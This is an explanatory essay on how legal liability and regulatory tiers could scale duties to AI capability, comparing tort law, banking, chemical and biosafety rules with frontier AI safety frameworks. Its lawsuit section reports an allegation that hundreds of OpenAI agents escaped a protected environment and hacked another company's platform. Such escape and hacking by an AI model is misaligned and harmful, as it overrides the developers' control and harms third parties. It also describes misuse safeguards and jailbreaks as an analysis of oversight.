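Birch could also spend $1 million a year on a team that would catch half of the poisonings that get past the filter. With the filter in place, the remaining expected loss is $200,000, so the team would prevent only $100,000 of it and Birch need not hire it. But if an update raised a user's chance of success to 1 in 10, the expected loss would be $200 million before the filter and $20 million after it. The team would then prevent $10 million a year, and Birch would have to hire it. Each new precaution is required once the loss it would prevent exceeds its cost, so no legislature has to set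 a capability threshold. The calculation does not depend on the companies' wealth.

The formula works badly when nobody knows P. Suppose an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion, and Birch could remove the risk for $50 million a year. Dividing B by L shows that Birch should pay if the chance of the pandemic is more than 1 in 200,000 a year. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year and the precaution is a waste of money. If another puts it at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion a year and skipping the precaution would be reckless. A jury would have no record of such pandemics from which to work out who is right. Hand acknowledged the general difficulty in Moisan v. Loftus (1949), where he wrote that only the cost of care can ever be put into figures, and often not even that.

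The formula is still useful for some decisions about catastrophic risks. Even the more relaxed expert would have to agree that Birch should take an effective precaution costing less than $1 million a year. But the formula gives no clear answer on expensive precautions, such as delaying a release by six months, and these are mostly what developers and their critics argue about.

When P is unknown, a court may look at what other companies do, but Hand explained the limits of this in The T.J. Hooper (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so they missed warnings of the storm. Hardly any tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but a suitable set was cheap and fairly reliable. Hand held the tugs liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and the courts must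 ultimately decide what care requires.

Under this rule, a frontier developer can't defend a poor safeguard merely by showing that its rivals' safeguards are equally poor. Industry practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, and a plaintiff's claim is much easier to prove if at least one competitor already uses the missing safeguard at an acceptable cost. The tug case is less helpful when no one has invented a safeguard that works, because the tugs' owners could have bought a radio.

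### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, defendants have to pay for harm caused by some activities even if they took every reasonable precaution. The classic source is Rylands v Fletcher (1868). Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They did not properly seal the old mine shafts they found, and water burst through into Fletcher's coal mine. The House of Lords held Rylands liable even though he had not been careless himself. The principle was that people who bring something onto their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes keep it at their own risk, at least where the use of the land is "non-natural".

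Judges have long been uncomfortable with this principle. In Leakey the Court of Appeal said that it had caused "continual trouble". In Transco v Stockport (2003), the House of Lords held that the owner of a block of flats was not liable for water that escaped from a three-inch pipe without negligence, because piping water to flats is an ordinary use of land. Australia's High Court had gone further in 1994 and absorbed the principle into negligence. It added that reasonable care with a dangerous substance may come close to a guarantee of safety, so the duty in Australia still grows steeply with the danger.

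American law has kept strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under Section 20 of the Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the development of some advanced AI systems this way. To win a negligence case, a victim must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. If a model does something harmful that nobody knew how to prevent, there may be no such precaution, and the victim would lose the case.

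Strict liability also affects whether a company carries on an activity at all. Suppose Birch has taken every precaution that the Hand formula requires, and its chatbot's advanced biology functions earn $3 million a year but cause $5 million a year in expected harm. Birch owes the victims nothing under negligence law and keeps the $3 million, but under strict liability it would lose $2 million a year on average, so it would switch the functions off.

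Whether that is a good result depends on how much the functions benefit everyone else. If medical researchers gain $4 million a year that Birch cannot charge for, the total benefit is $7 million, which exceeds the harm, and society is worse off without the functions. This is a serious objection to strict liability for AI in general, because developers collect only part of the value their models create, and a developer that releases its weights for free collects very little of it.

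Another objection is that AI seems to be in common usage, since people everywhere use chatbots. Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether a court defines the activity as using AI or as training frontier models, which only a few companies do. The second definition seems better, since the victim is suing the company that built the model.

In Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for shipping a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He reasoned that negligence law was adequate because ordinary care would probably have prevented the leak. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that loses its model weights through poor security should face a negligence claim. Strict liability is easier to justify where a large risk of physical harm remains even with the best available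 methods. That may be true of a few dangerous AI abilities, but it is not true of most chatbot uses.

Neither kind of liability deters much when the harm exceeds what the defendant could pay. A company worth $500 billion that causes a $10 trillion loss pays at most a twentieth of it. Insurance might not cover the rest. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer had been risking a much larger one. That could work if small accidents come first, but otherwise the only useful duties are those that apply before the harm, such as those imposed by statute.

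### Capacity in the duties of states

International law has its own version of reasonable care, called due diligence. It requires a state to make the efforts that can reasonably be expected of it, but not to guarantee that they succeed. International judges have tied the standard of care to capacity more openly than domestic courts have.

The leading case concerns the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. In its 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide, though it had not committed it. The Court held that a state must use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide, and that how much a state must do varies greatly with its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it. That capacity depends partly on distance and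 on political and other links. Serbia had an unusually large capacity because it had supplied the Bosnian Serb army with money and weapons.

Under the judgment, the duty begins when a state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it, so a state cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to find out. Nor can it excuse inaction by proving that its own efforts would have failed, since the efforts of several states together might have succeeded. Financial compensation was harder to establish than a breach of the duty. The Court awarded Bosnia none because nobody had shown that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried.

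Capacity has a larger role in climate law. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 calls on countries to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. The phrase combines past contribution with present ability, much as Caney does. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that the required diligence is stringent and becomes more demanding as a state develops and its capacity grows. The Court also held that limited capabilities do not fully exempt a state, and that a country's status as developed or developing can change.

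This is the clearest statement by a major court that a duty should grow with the capability of whoever bears it. Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one concerns the capability of states, measured in money, technology and institutions. If the same reasoning applied to AI, the heaviest duties would fall on the few countries where frontier developers work, because those countries can inspect and stop the companies. The opinion would give much less direct support to a claim that a company owes more because its model is more capable.

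### Lawsuits against AI developers

American plaintiffs have begun to use the domestic doctrines against AI companies, mostly over harm to individual users. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, counted seven new product liability suits filed against OpenAI that month by victims and their families. Redmond (2026), in *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, describes a March 2026 suit in which a Pennsylvania woman alleges that long conversations with ChatGPT caused her severe psychiatric harm and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safeguards. In a suit filed in June 2026, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses OpenAI of introducing ChatGPT carelessly "despite knowing the danger". Knowledge is important in these cases, as it was in Menlove's, but capability is less important because even a fairly weak chatbot can encourage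 a vulnerable person to self-harm.

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the makers of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to it, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence, and accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless.

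In Walters v. OpenAI, a radio host sued for defamation because ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. He argued that a prudent company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. The Georgia court rejected this argument because it would put OpenAI at fault for operating ChatGPT at all, no matter how much care it took. Walters had to show what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he had not. The ruling illustrates the gap in negligence law that Weil wants strict liability to fill. But the case concerned a false statement that its only reader did not believe, and a court might well be less lenient toward the developer of a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

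Governments and campaigners have since asked judges for orders that would restrict development itself. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida asked in September for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. Eight other states sued in October to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. The eight states' demand resembles an if-then commitment that a court would enforce, although there is no agreed test for whether a model is aligned.

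The broadest request came on November 12, 2026, when Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that violate other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

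- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health or property of the community. They allege that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. Their central argument is that the danger will keep rising as the companies increase the capabilities of systems they neither understand nor control.

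Much of the evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". These statements make it hard for the companies to claim that they could not foresee catastrophic harm. A jury might well compare them to Menlove, who kept his haystack despite warnings that it could catch fire.

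These warnings are much weaker as estimates of P. Amodei's 25 percent covers the whole future of AI, including what other companies and governments do, so it is not the probability that Anthropic's next model will injure someone, let alone the amount by which a particular safeguard would reduce that probability. Relying on warnings also discourages executives from voicing their fears. A court could limit that effect by judging every developer on what a careful developer would know, whatever its chief executive has said in public.

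Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports skepticism among lawyers about suing to prevent an AI disaster. Negligence law normally requires an injury that has already occurred, and courts are reluctant to forbid conduct because of a harm that may be years away. In California, plaintiffs in unfair competition cases must also have lost money or property themselves, which is probably why the nonprofits claim, as Swenson reports, that they had to divert resources from other work. The state's supreme court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case about a medical association. A judge may be more willing to order specific safeguards against hacking, which has already happened, than to end frontier development at five companies.

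By November 13, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims, and Florida's motion was still pending. The 2025 rulings establish only that a negligence claim over a chatbot's design can survive an early challenge and that releasing a chatbot that can make mistakes is not automatically negligent. Neither court had to decide whether a developer is liable to strangers when a user commits a crime with its model, or whether building a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity.

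## How regulators grade duties in banking, chemicals, biology and online platforms

A statute can impose duties before anyone has been hurt, but its drafters have to decide in advance who will owe which duties. Regulators have done this for decades with banks, chemical plants and laboratories, and the European Union now does it with online platforms. They usually base the duties on something easier to observe than danger itself, such as tonnes of chlorine or millions of users.

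### Banks

The failure of a very large bank can bring down others that lent to it. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, regulators agreed that the biggest banks should hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A score determines which banks must do so, based on thirteen indicators of a bank's size, cross-border business, links with other financial firms, complexity and how hard it would be to replace. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a worldwide sample of large banks. The score is the weighted average of these shares, in hundredths of a percentage point.

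A bank that scores 130 becomes a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and must hold extra capital equal to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which count safe loans for less than risky ones. This surcharge rises to 1.5 percent at a score of 230, 2 percent at 330, 2.5 percent at 430 and 3.5 percent at 530. For example, a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and 2.2 percent of the sample's total on every indicator scores 220, so its surcharge is $10 billion. If its share grows to 2.4 percent and its risk-weighted assets stay the same, its score rises to 240 and its surcharge to $15 billion.

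Regulators rescore the banks every year. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) has 29 banks. Two had moved up a level since the previous year, and one had moved down. The Basel Committee (2025), the group of central banks and supervisors that designed the score, publishes the sample totals and each bank's figures, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. Because the score is a share, it works as a relative threshold. If every large bank doubled in size, no surcharge rate would change, even though each failure would do more damage.

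The United States also has tiers for banks that are large but not globally important. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) lists the main requirements added at each tier since 2020. In this table, a stress test estimates whether a bank would have enough capital in a severe recession, and liquidity is a bank's ability to pay out cash quickly.

| Total assets | Main additions |
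|---|---|
| $100 billion to $250 billion | Stress test by the Federal Reserve every two years; liquidity rules |
| $250 billion to $700 billion | Federal Reserve test every year; the bank's own test every two years; a further limit on borrowing; tighter liquidity rules |
| $700 billion or more | The bank's own test every year; stricter liquidity rules; paper losses on some securities reduce capital |
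| Any G-SIB | The capital surcharge; a stricter limit on borrowing; a required amount of funding that can absorb losses |

### Chemical plants

In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy released a cloud of dioxin over the surrounding towns. The European law on major industrial accidents is named after Seveso. Its current version, Seveso III or *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), sorts sites into a lower and an upper tier by the tonnes of dangerous substances they hold, with lower thresholds for more dangerous substances. For one form of ammonium nitrate, the lower tier starts at 350 tonnes and the upper tier at 2,500. For a less explosive form, the thresholds are 5,000 and 10,000 tonnes.

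A lower-tier operator must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator must also submit a safety report, prepare an emergency plan for the site, and give the authorities the information they need to prepare one for the surrounding area. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years.

Without a summation rule, an operator could keep ten poisons on one site, each just below its own threshold, and stay out of the tier. The Directive therefore requires the operator to divide the quantity of each substance by its threshold and add up the fractions, with separate sums for toxic, physical and environmental hazards. If any sum reaches 1, the site is in the tier. Chlorine and bromine, for example, count towards the same sum because both are toxic to inhale. The thresholds for the lower and upper tiers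 are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 20 and 100 tonnes for bromine.

| Stock | Lower-tier sum | Upper-tier sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 t chlorine, 8 t bromine | 4/10 + 8/20 = 0.8 | 4/25 + 8/100 = 0.24 | Outside both tiers |
| 6 t chlorine, 10 t bromine | 6/10 + 10/20 = 1.1 | 6/25 + 10/100 = 0.34 | Lower tier |
| 20 t chlorine, 30 t bromine | 20/10 + 30/20 = 3.5 | 20/25 + 30/100 = 1.1 | Upper tier |

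The third site is in the upper tier even though it holds less than the upper-tier quantity of either substance. A similar sum might suit an AI model that falls just short of the threshold for several dangerous tasks, but nobody has agreed on what those thresholds should be.

### Laboratories

Laboratories that handle infectious agents use four biosafety levels, on which Anthropic later modeled its AI safeguards. At level 1, staff work on an open bench and wash their hands. Level 2 restricts access and requires ventilated cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets. Level 3 adds double doors and a flow of air into the room. Level 4, for agents such as Ebola virus, requires an isolated zone and either air-supplied suits or completely enclosed cabinets.

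Lab Manager explains that a risk assessment determines the biosafety level, and the same organism can call for different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. For example, a laboratory can do some tests on a tuberculosis patient's sample at level 2, but it needs level 3 to grow the bacteria. The WHO admits in a draft of its laboratory manual's fourth edition that earlier editions had led people to believe that the agent alone determines the level.

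Under an earlier edition of the American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, assessors also consider how well staff can control the hazards. Skill can therefore justify lighter precautions, whereas in negligence law it raises what a court expects. The two approaches are compatible because skilled people reduce a risk only if they use their skill.

The biosafety system is the most flexible and least binding of the four. The current American manual, the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory because, as it sensibly explains, no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. Some institutions nevertheless treat it as a regulation.

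### Online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to EDAA's *DSA Obligations for Very Large Online Platforms*, companies must report their user numbers every six months. Once the European Commission designates a service, the company has four months to comply. It must then assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and pay for an independent audit every year. According to CyberInsider, these risks include illegal content, risks to minors and effects on users' health.

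The European Commission can apply the threshold to part of a product. It designated WhatsApp as a very large online platform because of its Channels feature, which lets people broadcast to a wide audience, rather than its private messaging (European Commission, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026). On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. There are now 28 designated services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

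OpenAI had declared 159.1 million European users for ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). That was already more than three times the threshold. The number of users is a reasonable trigger for duties about illegal content, which does more harm the more people see it, but it would be a poor trigger for duties about dangerous biology. If Birch had 50,000 users and its chatbot became able to guide novices through making a pathogen, Birch would still be far below the top tier.

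### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew through several regulatory tiers and then collapsed, which makes it a useful test of graded duties. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter standards on American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* describes how the Fed then exempted those banks from several requirements. The Fed also raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion.

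Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors, and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover, and it put much of the money into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value and customers began to withdraw deposits. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected withdrawals of over $100 billion more the day after. Regulators closed the bank on March 10. The bank had about $212 billion in assets, more than four times the 2010 threshold but below the 2018 threshold.

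The Federal Reserve's own review, published that spring, blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but also found that the new thresholds had delayed closer supervision by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours fell by over 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing rapidly. When the bank moved up a tier in 2021, its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20. The new team inherited a satisfactory rating, which made a downgrade harder, and the first downgrade came only in August 2022. Supervisors had also been reluctant to apply large-bank standards early because policymakers had told them to lighten the burden on smaller banks.

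Even after the bank crossed $100 billion in June 2021, long transition periods postponed some of its duties. Its first Fed stress test was due in 2024, but would have come in 2020 under the earlier rules.

Staff at the Federal Reserve also estimated how the bank would have fared under the earlier rules. It would have had to subtract $1.9 billion of paper losses from its capital. It would also have fallen short of a liquidity rule that required enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, by about $8 billion in December 2022 and $14 billion in February 2023. But an extra $14 billion would have covered only about a third of the withdrawals on March 9. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* adds that the liquidity rules were not necessarily designed to catch the bank's kind of problem. The earlier rules would probably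 have helped most by forcing the bank to change course a year or two before the run.

The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first review as rushed and limited in scope, and announces a second by an outside firm, Starling. Starling's initial findings, published in September 2026, reassess three earlier government reviews. Starling blames a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors rather than deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*.

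Critics doubt that the second review is independent. In a June 2026 letter, members of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 rules. They added that Michelle Bowman, the Fed official who hired the firm, had voted for those rules. In *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, Appel (2026) likewise blames decisions by the Fed's board.

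The two explanations are compatible. Cautious supervisors waited for more evidence, and the higher thresholds gave them a reason to wait. The 2018 and 2019 changes probably made the failure more likely, though nobody can tell by how much from a single bank.

### Staying just below a threshold

The Fed's staff noted that under the earlier rules Silicon Valley Bank might have limited its growth to avoid the extra duties. Other banks have done this. Economists call it "bunching" when more firms are just below a threshold than expected.

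In 1995, to increase lending in poorer neighborhoods, American regulators introduced a more demanding evaluation of that lending for banks with at least $250 million in assets. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) reports that banks bunched significantly below that figure from 1996 to 2004 but not from 1986 to 1993. The full paper of the same title (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) compares how banks near the threshold and other banks changed after the reform. It finds that those near the threshold slowed their growth and lent less in poorer areas by rejecting more loan applications, and that other banks did not make up the difference.

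Larger banks also respond to size thresholds. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the 2010 thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. The Cleveland Fed study compared bank sizes in each quarter from 2016 to 2023, before and after the thresholds changed in 2019. While the $50 billion threshold applied, about 75 percent of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below it, compared with the half expected from an even spread. After regulators removed the threshold, this cluster shrank and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. A new cluster appeared at around $90 billion, below the new $100 billion threshold, and a weaker one appeared below $250 billion, where the additional duties are lighter.

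The new thresholds did not stop banks from growing. Five crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before, though such small numbers cannot show much. The cost banks were avoiding seems to have been modest. The Cleveland Fed cites an estimate by Alvero, Ando and Xiao that the rules cost a bank with just over $50 billion in assets about $4 million a year, or 0.008 percent of those assets. Only about $1 million of that came from the $50 billion threshold itself. If banks will hold back growth to save so little, an AI developer might well stay below a threshold to avoid a much more expensive duty, especially if it could do so without making its model less useful.

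### What makes tiers work, and how AI differs

Tiers work best when two inspectors would measure the trigger the same way, as they would with tonnes or total assets. The trigger must also reflect the degree of danger. The Kansas City Fed's *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?* explains that regulators use size to approximate the damage a failure would do, and that the choice of cutoff can be subjective. Size is a weak indicator of how likely a bank is to fail. A standard measure of funding made Silicon Valley Bank look stable because it did not distinguish insured deposits from large uninsured ones.

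Someone other than the regulated company should decide which tier it belongs in. Bank supervisors can examine a bank's accounts, and the European Commission can use other evidence if it doubts the user numbers a platform reports. Biosafety oversight is weaker on this point because the institution that wants to do an experiment often assesses the risk itself.

Companies also need to know their duties in advance. A plant manager who plans to store 25 tonnes of chlorine can look up the upper-tier duties and prepare for them before delivery. Advance notice should make long transition periods unnecessary, but Silicon Valley Bank still received them. Fixed duties also need enforcement. Member states reported that 407 upper-tier chemical sites in the EU had no emergency plan for the surrounding area at the end of 2014.

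Finally, regulators need the power to move a company to another tier and the willingness to use it. The G-SIB list changes every year, whereas the Fed had the power to impose stricter standards on banks above $100 billion but largely chose not to. Thresholds may also need revision. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that banking associations asked the Fed in June 2026 to raise the 2019 thresholds to account for inflation and economic growth, and to index them in future. Inflation is a good reason to adjust a threshold set in dollars, but not one set in tonnes of chlorine or one based on whether a chatbot can guide a novice to a pathogen.

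AI differs from all four systems because a developer learns what a model can do only after building it. The plant manager knows how much chlorine is coming, and a bank can watch its assets approach $100 billion. Birch tests a model after training it, when the weights already exist and could be stolen. Birch knows beforehand how much computing power it will use, but that is only a rough guide to capability. A better precedent is how laboratories handle an unidentified biological agent, taking stricter precautions until they know what it is.

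AI capabilities also change within months. Chatbots' laboratory advice, for example, improved between 2025 and 2026. Unlike chlorine, which does not become more toxic in storage, a model can improve after its release when users connect it to better tools.

Suppose the chance of Birch's chatbot enabling a poisoner doubles every six months. Under the Digital Services Act's timetable, up to six months could pass before Birch's next report, and another four before its new duties applied. By then the chance would be about three times as high, even if the Commission decided instantly. Silicon Valley Bank had more than two years between crossing $100 billion and its first stress test. Over a delay that long, the chance of the chatbot enabling a poisoner would rise more than sixteenfold. Safeguards against theft and misuse therefore cannot have a transition period.

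## Duties triggered by what a model can do

Deciding before training a model what to do if it turns out to be dangerous can save an AI developer from needing a transition period. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed that developers publish such policies, stating which model abilities they could handle safely with their existing protections and when they would stop and wait for better ones. Anthropic published the first on September 19, 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These policies are now called frontier safety frameworks, and most center on capability thresholds.

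In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described developers' safety promises as "if-then commitments". If a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place, and it will hold the model back until Y is ready. One of his examples was a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that consumers could not easily get that help.

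### Why capability is an attractive trigger

A capability threshold tracks danger more closely than a threshold based on a company's size or number of users. Under it, Birch has the heavier duty, however small Birch is, and Alder has to do little more than testing. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic makes a similar point about regulation when it asks those deciding which developers must submit risk analyses not to burden smaller ones unnecessarily.

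Thresholds also let people agree on a policy when they disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. METR hoped its proposal would appeal both to those who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to those who thought it too early to worry. Suppose guarding a model against misuse and theft costs $50 million a year. One researcher expects dangerous models in 2027 and another in 2047, so they will not agree on whether to spend the money now. But both can accept a promise to spend it once a model reaches the threshold, because the first gets protection when models become dangerous and the second expects to pay nothing until 2047.

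This agreement is only partial, because safeguards take time to build. If good security takes two years, the developer has to start work two years before a model reaches the threshold, so the researchers' disagreement about when that will happen still matters. An earlier threshold that is easier to measure and requires less of the developer would help. Anthropic says such thresholds may be sensible for automated AI research but has not added them.

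A public threshold can also change priorities inside a company. Safety work often needs several teams to cooperate and can conflict with commercial goals, so staff may keep postponing it unless it has a deadline. Anthropic regards the pressure to do this work as one of the successes of its earlier policies.

### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for example, starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm. Here, a novice wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the expertise. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

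The threshold describes what a model must be able to do for the threat to become real. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021.

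That date matters because if OpenAI compared its models with today's tools, including its rivals' chatbots, each new release would make the next one look harmless. Birch's duty could then disappear because a competitor had improved, as it did under the relative level described earlier. With a fixed date, the duty stays in place however many other companies release dangerous models. Anthropic similarly suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for its novel weapons threshold.

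OpenAI then tests the model. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian rules, uses the same wording for the middle of its three biological tiers and explains the testing. OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the results with scores it chose in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached the threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, because the tests only approximate what a novice could do in a laboratory. OpenAI therefore also considers attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help, and more expensive tests by outside organizations. It treats each round of results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

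OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. The results of the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, do not show that the chatbots enabled novices to make a virus. They are also weak evidence that the chatbots did not, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a substantial effect.

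A model at the High level needs security controls while OpenAI is developing it, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. Anthropic's plans for a comparable level give a more concrete idea of what this involves. In October 2024 Anthropic described four layers of protection against misuse:

- checks on customers who need weaker restrictions, such as safety testers
- classifiers, which are small models that read questions and answers as they appear and can interrupt a dangerous reply
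- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model
- a procedure for finding and quickly fixing jailbreaks, the tricks that users employ to get around the other layers

At OpenAI, staff write up the test results in one report and the safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reads both and may recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets its leadership accept or reject that advice, while a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also promises to reassess its safeguards if new evidence emerges. Review is more regular at Anthropic, which must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain any important departure from the safeguards it described in the last one.

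### Three frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still treated it as current on November 12. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting them, but OpenAI was still using them on September 1, when it announced that its model Astra had reached one. The entries for Google DeepMind come from version 3.0 of its framework, published in 2025.

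| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| First biological threshold | The model can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | The model gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
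| What the company must do | Maintain or improve its filters, access controls, jailbreak testing and security | Secure the model during development; "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | Protect the weights and add safeguards before release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An internal governance body |

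The companies' lists of risks differ, so the same ability can trigger a formal duty at one company and only the ordinary usage rules at another. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, the area in which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports the company's first model at the "Critical" level. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies, whereas Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

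The companies' biological thresholds look similar but are based on different things. Anthropic and OpenAI define theirs by what a person could do with the model. Google DeepMind also considers how much harm to expect, which brings its threshold close to a risk threshold. Microsoft uses a four-level scale. It rates a model "High" if it helps someone with a science education make a known weapon, and "Critical" if it greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. If Birch's chatbot could guide someone who had never studied biology, it might be rated Critical at Microsoft but High at OpenAI.

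OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Such a model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never intends to release it. Extending the duty to unreleased models at this level is sensible because they could be stolen.

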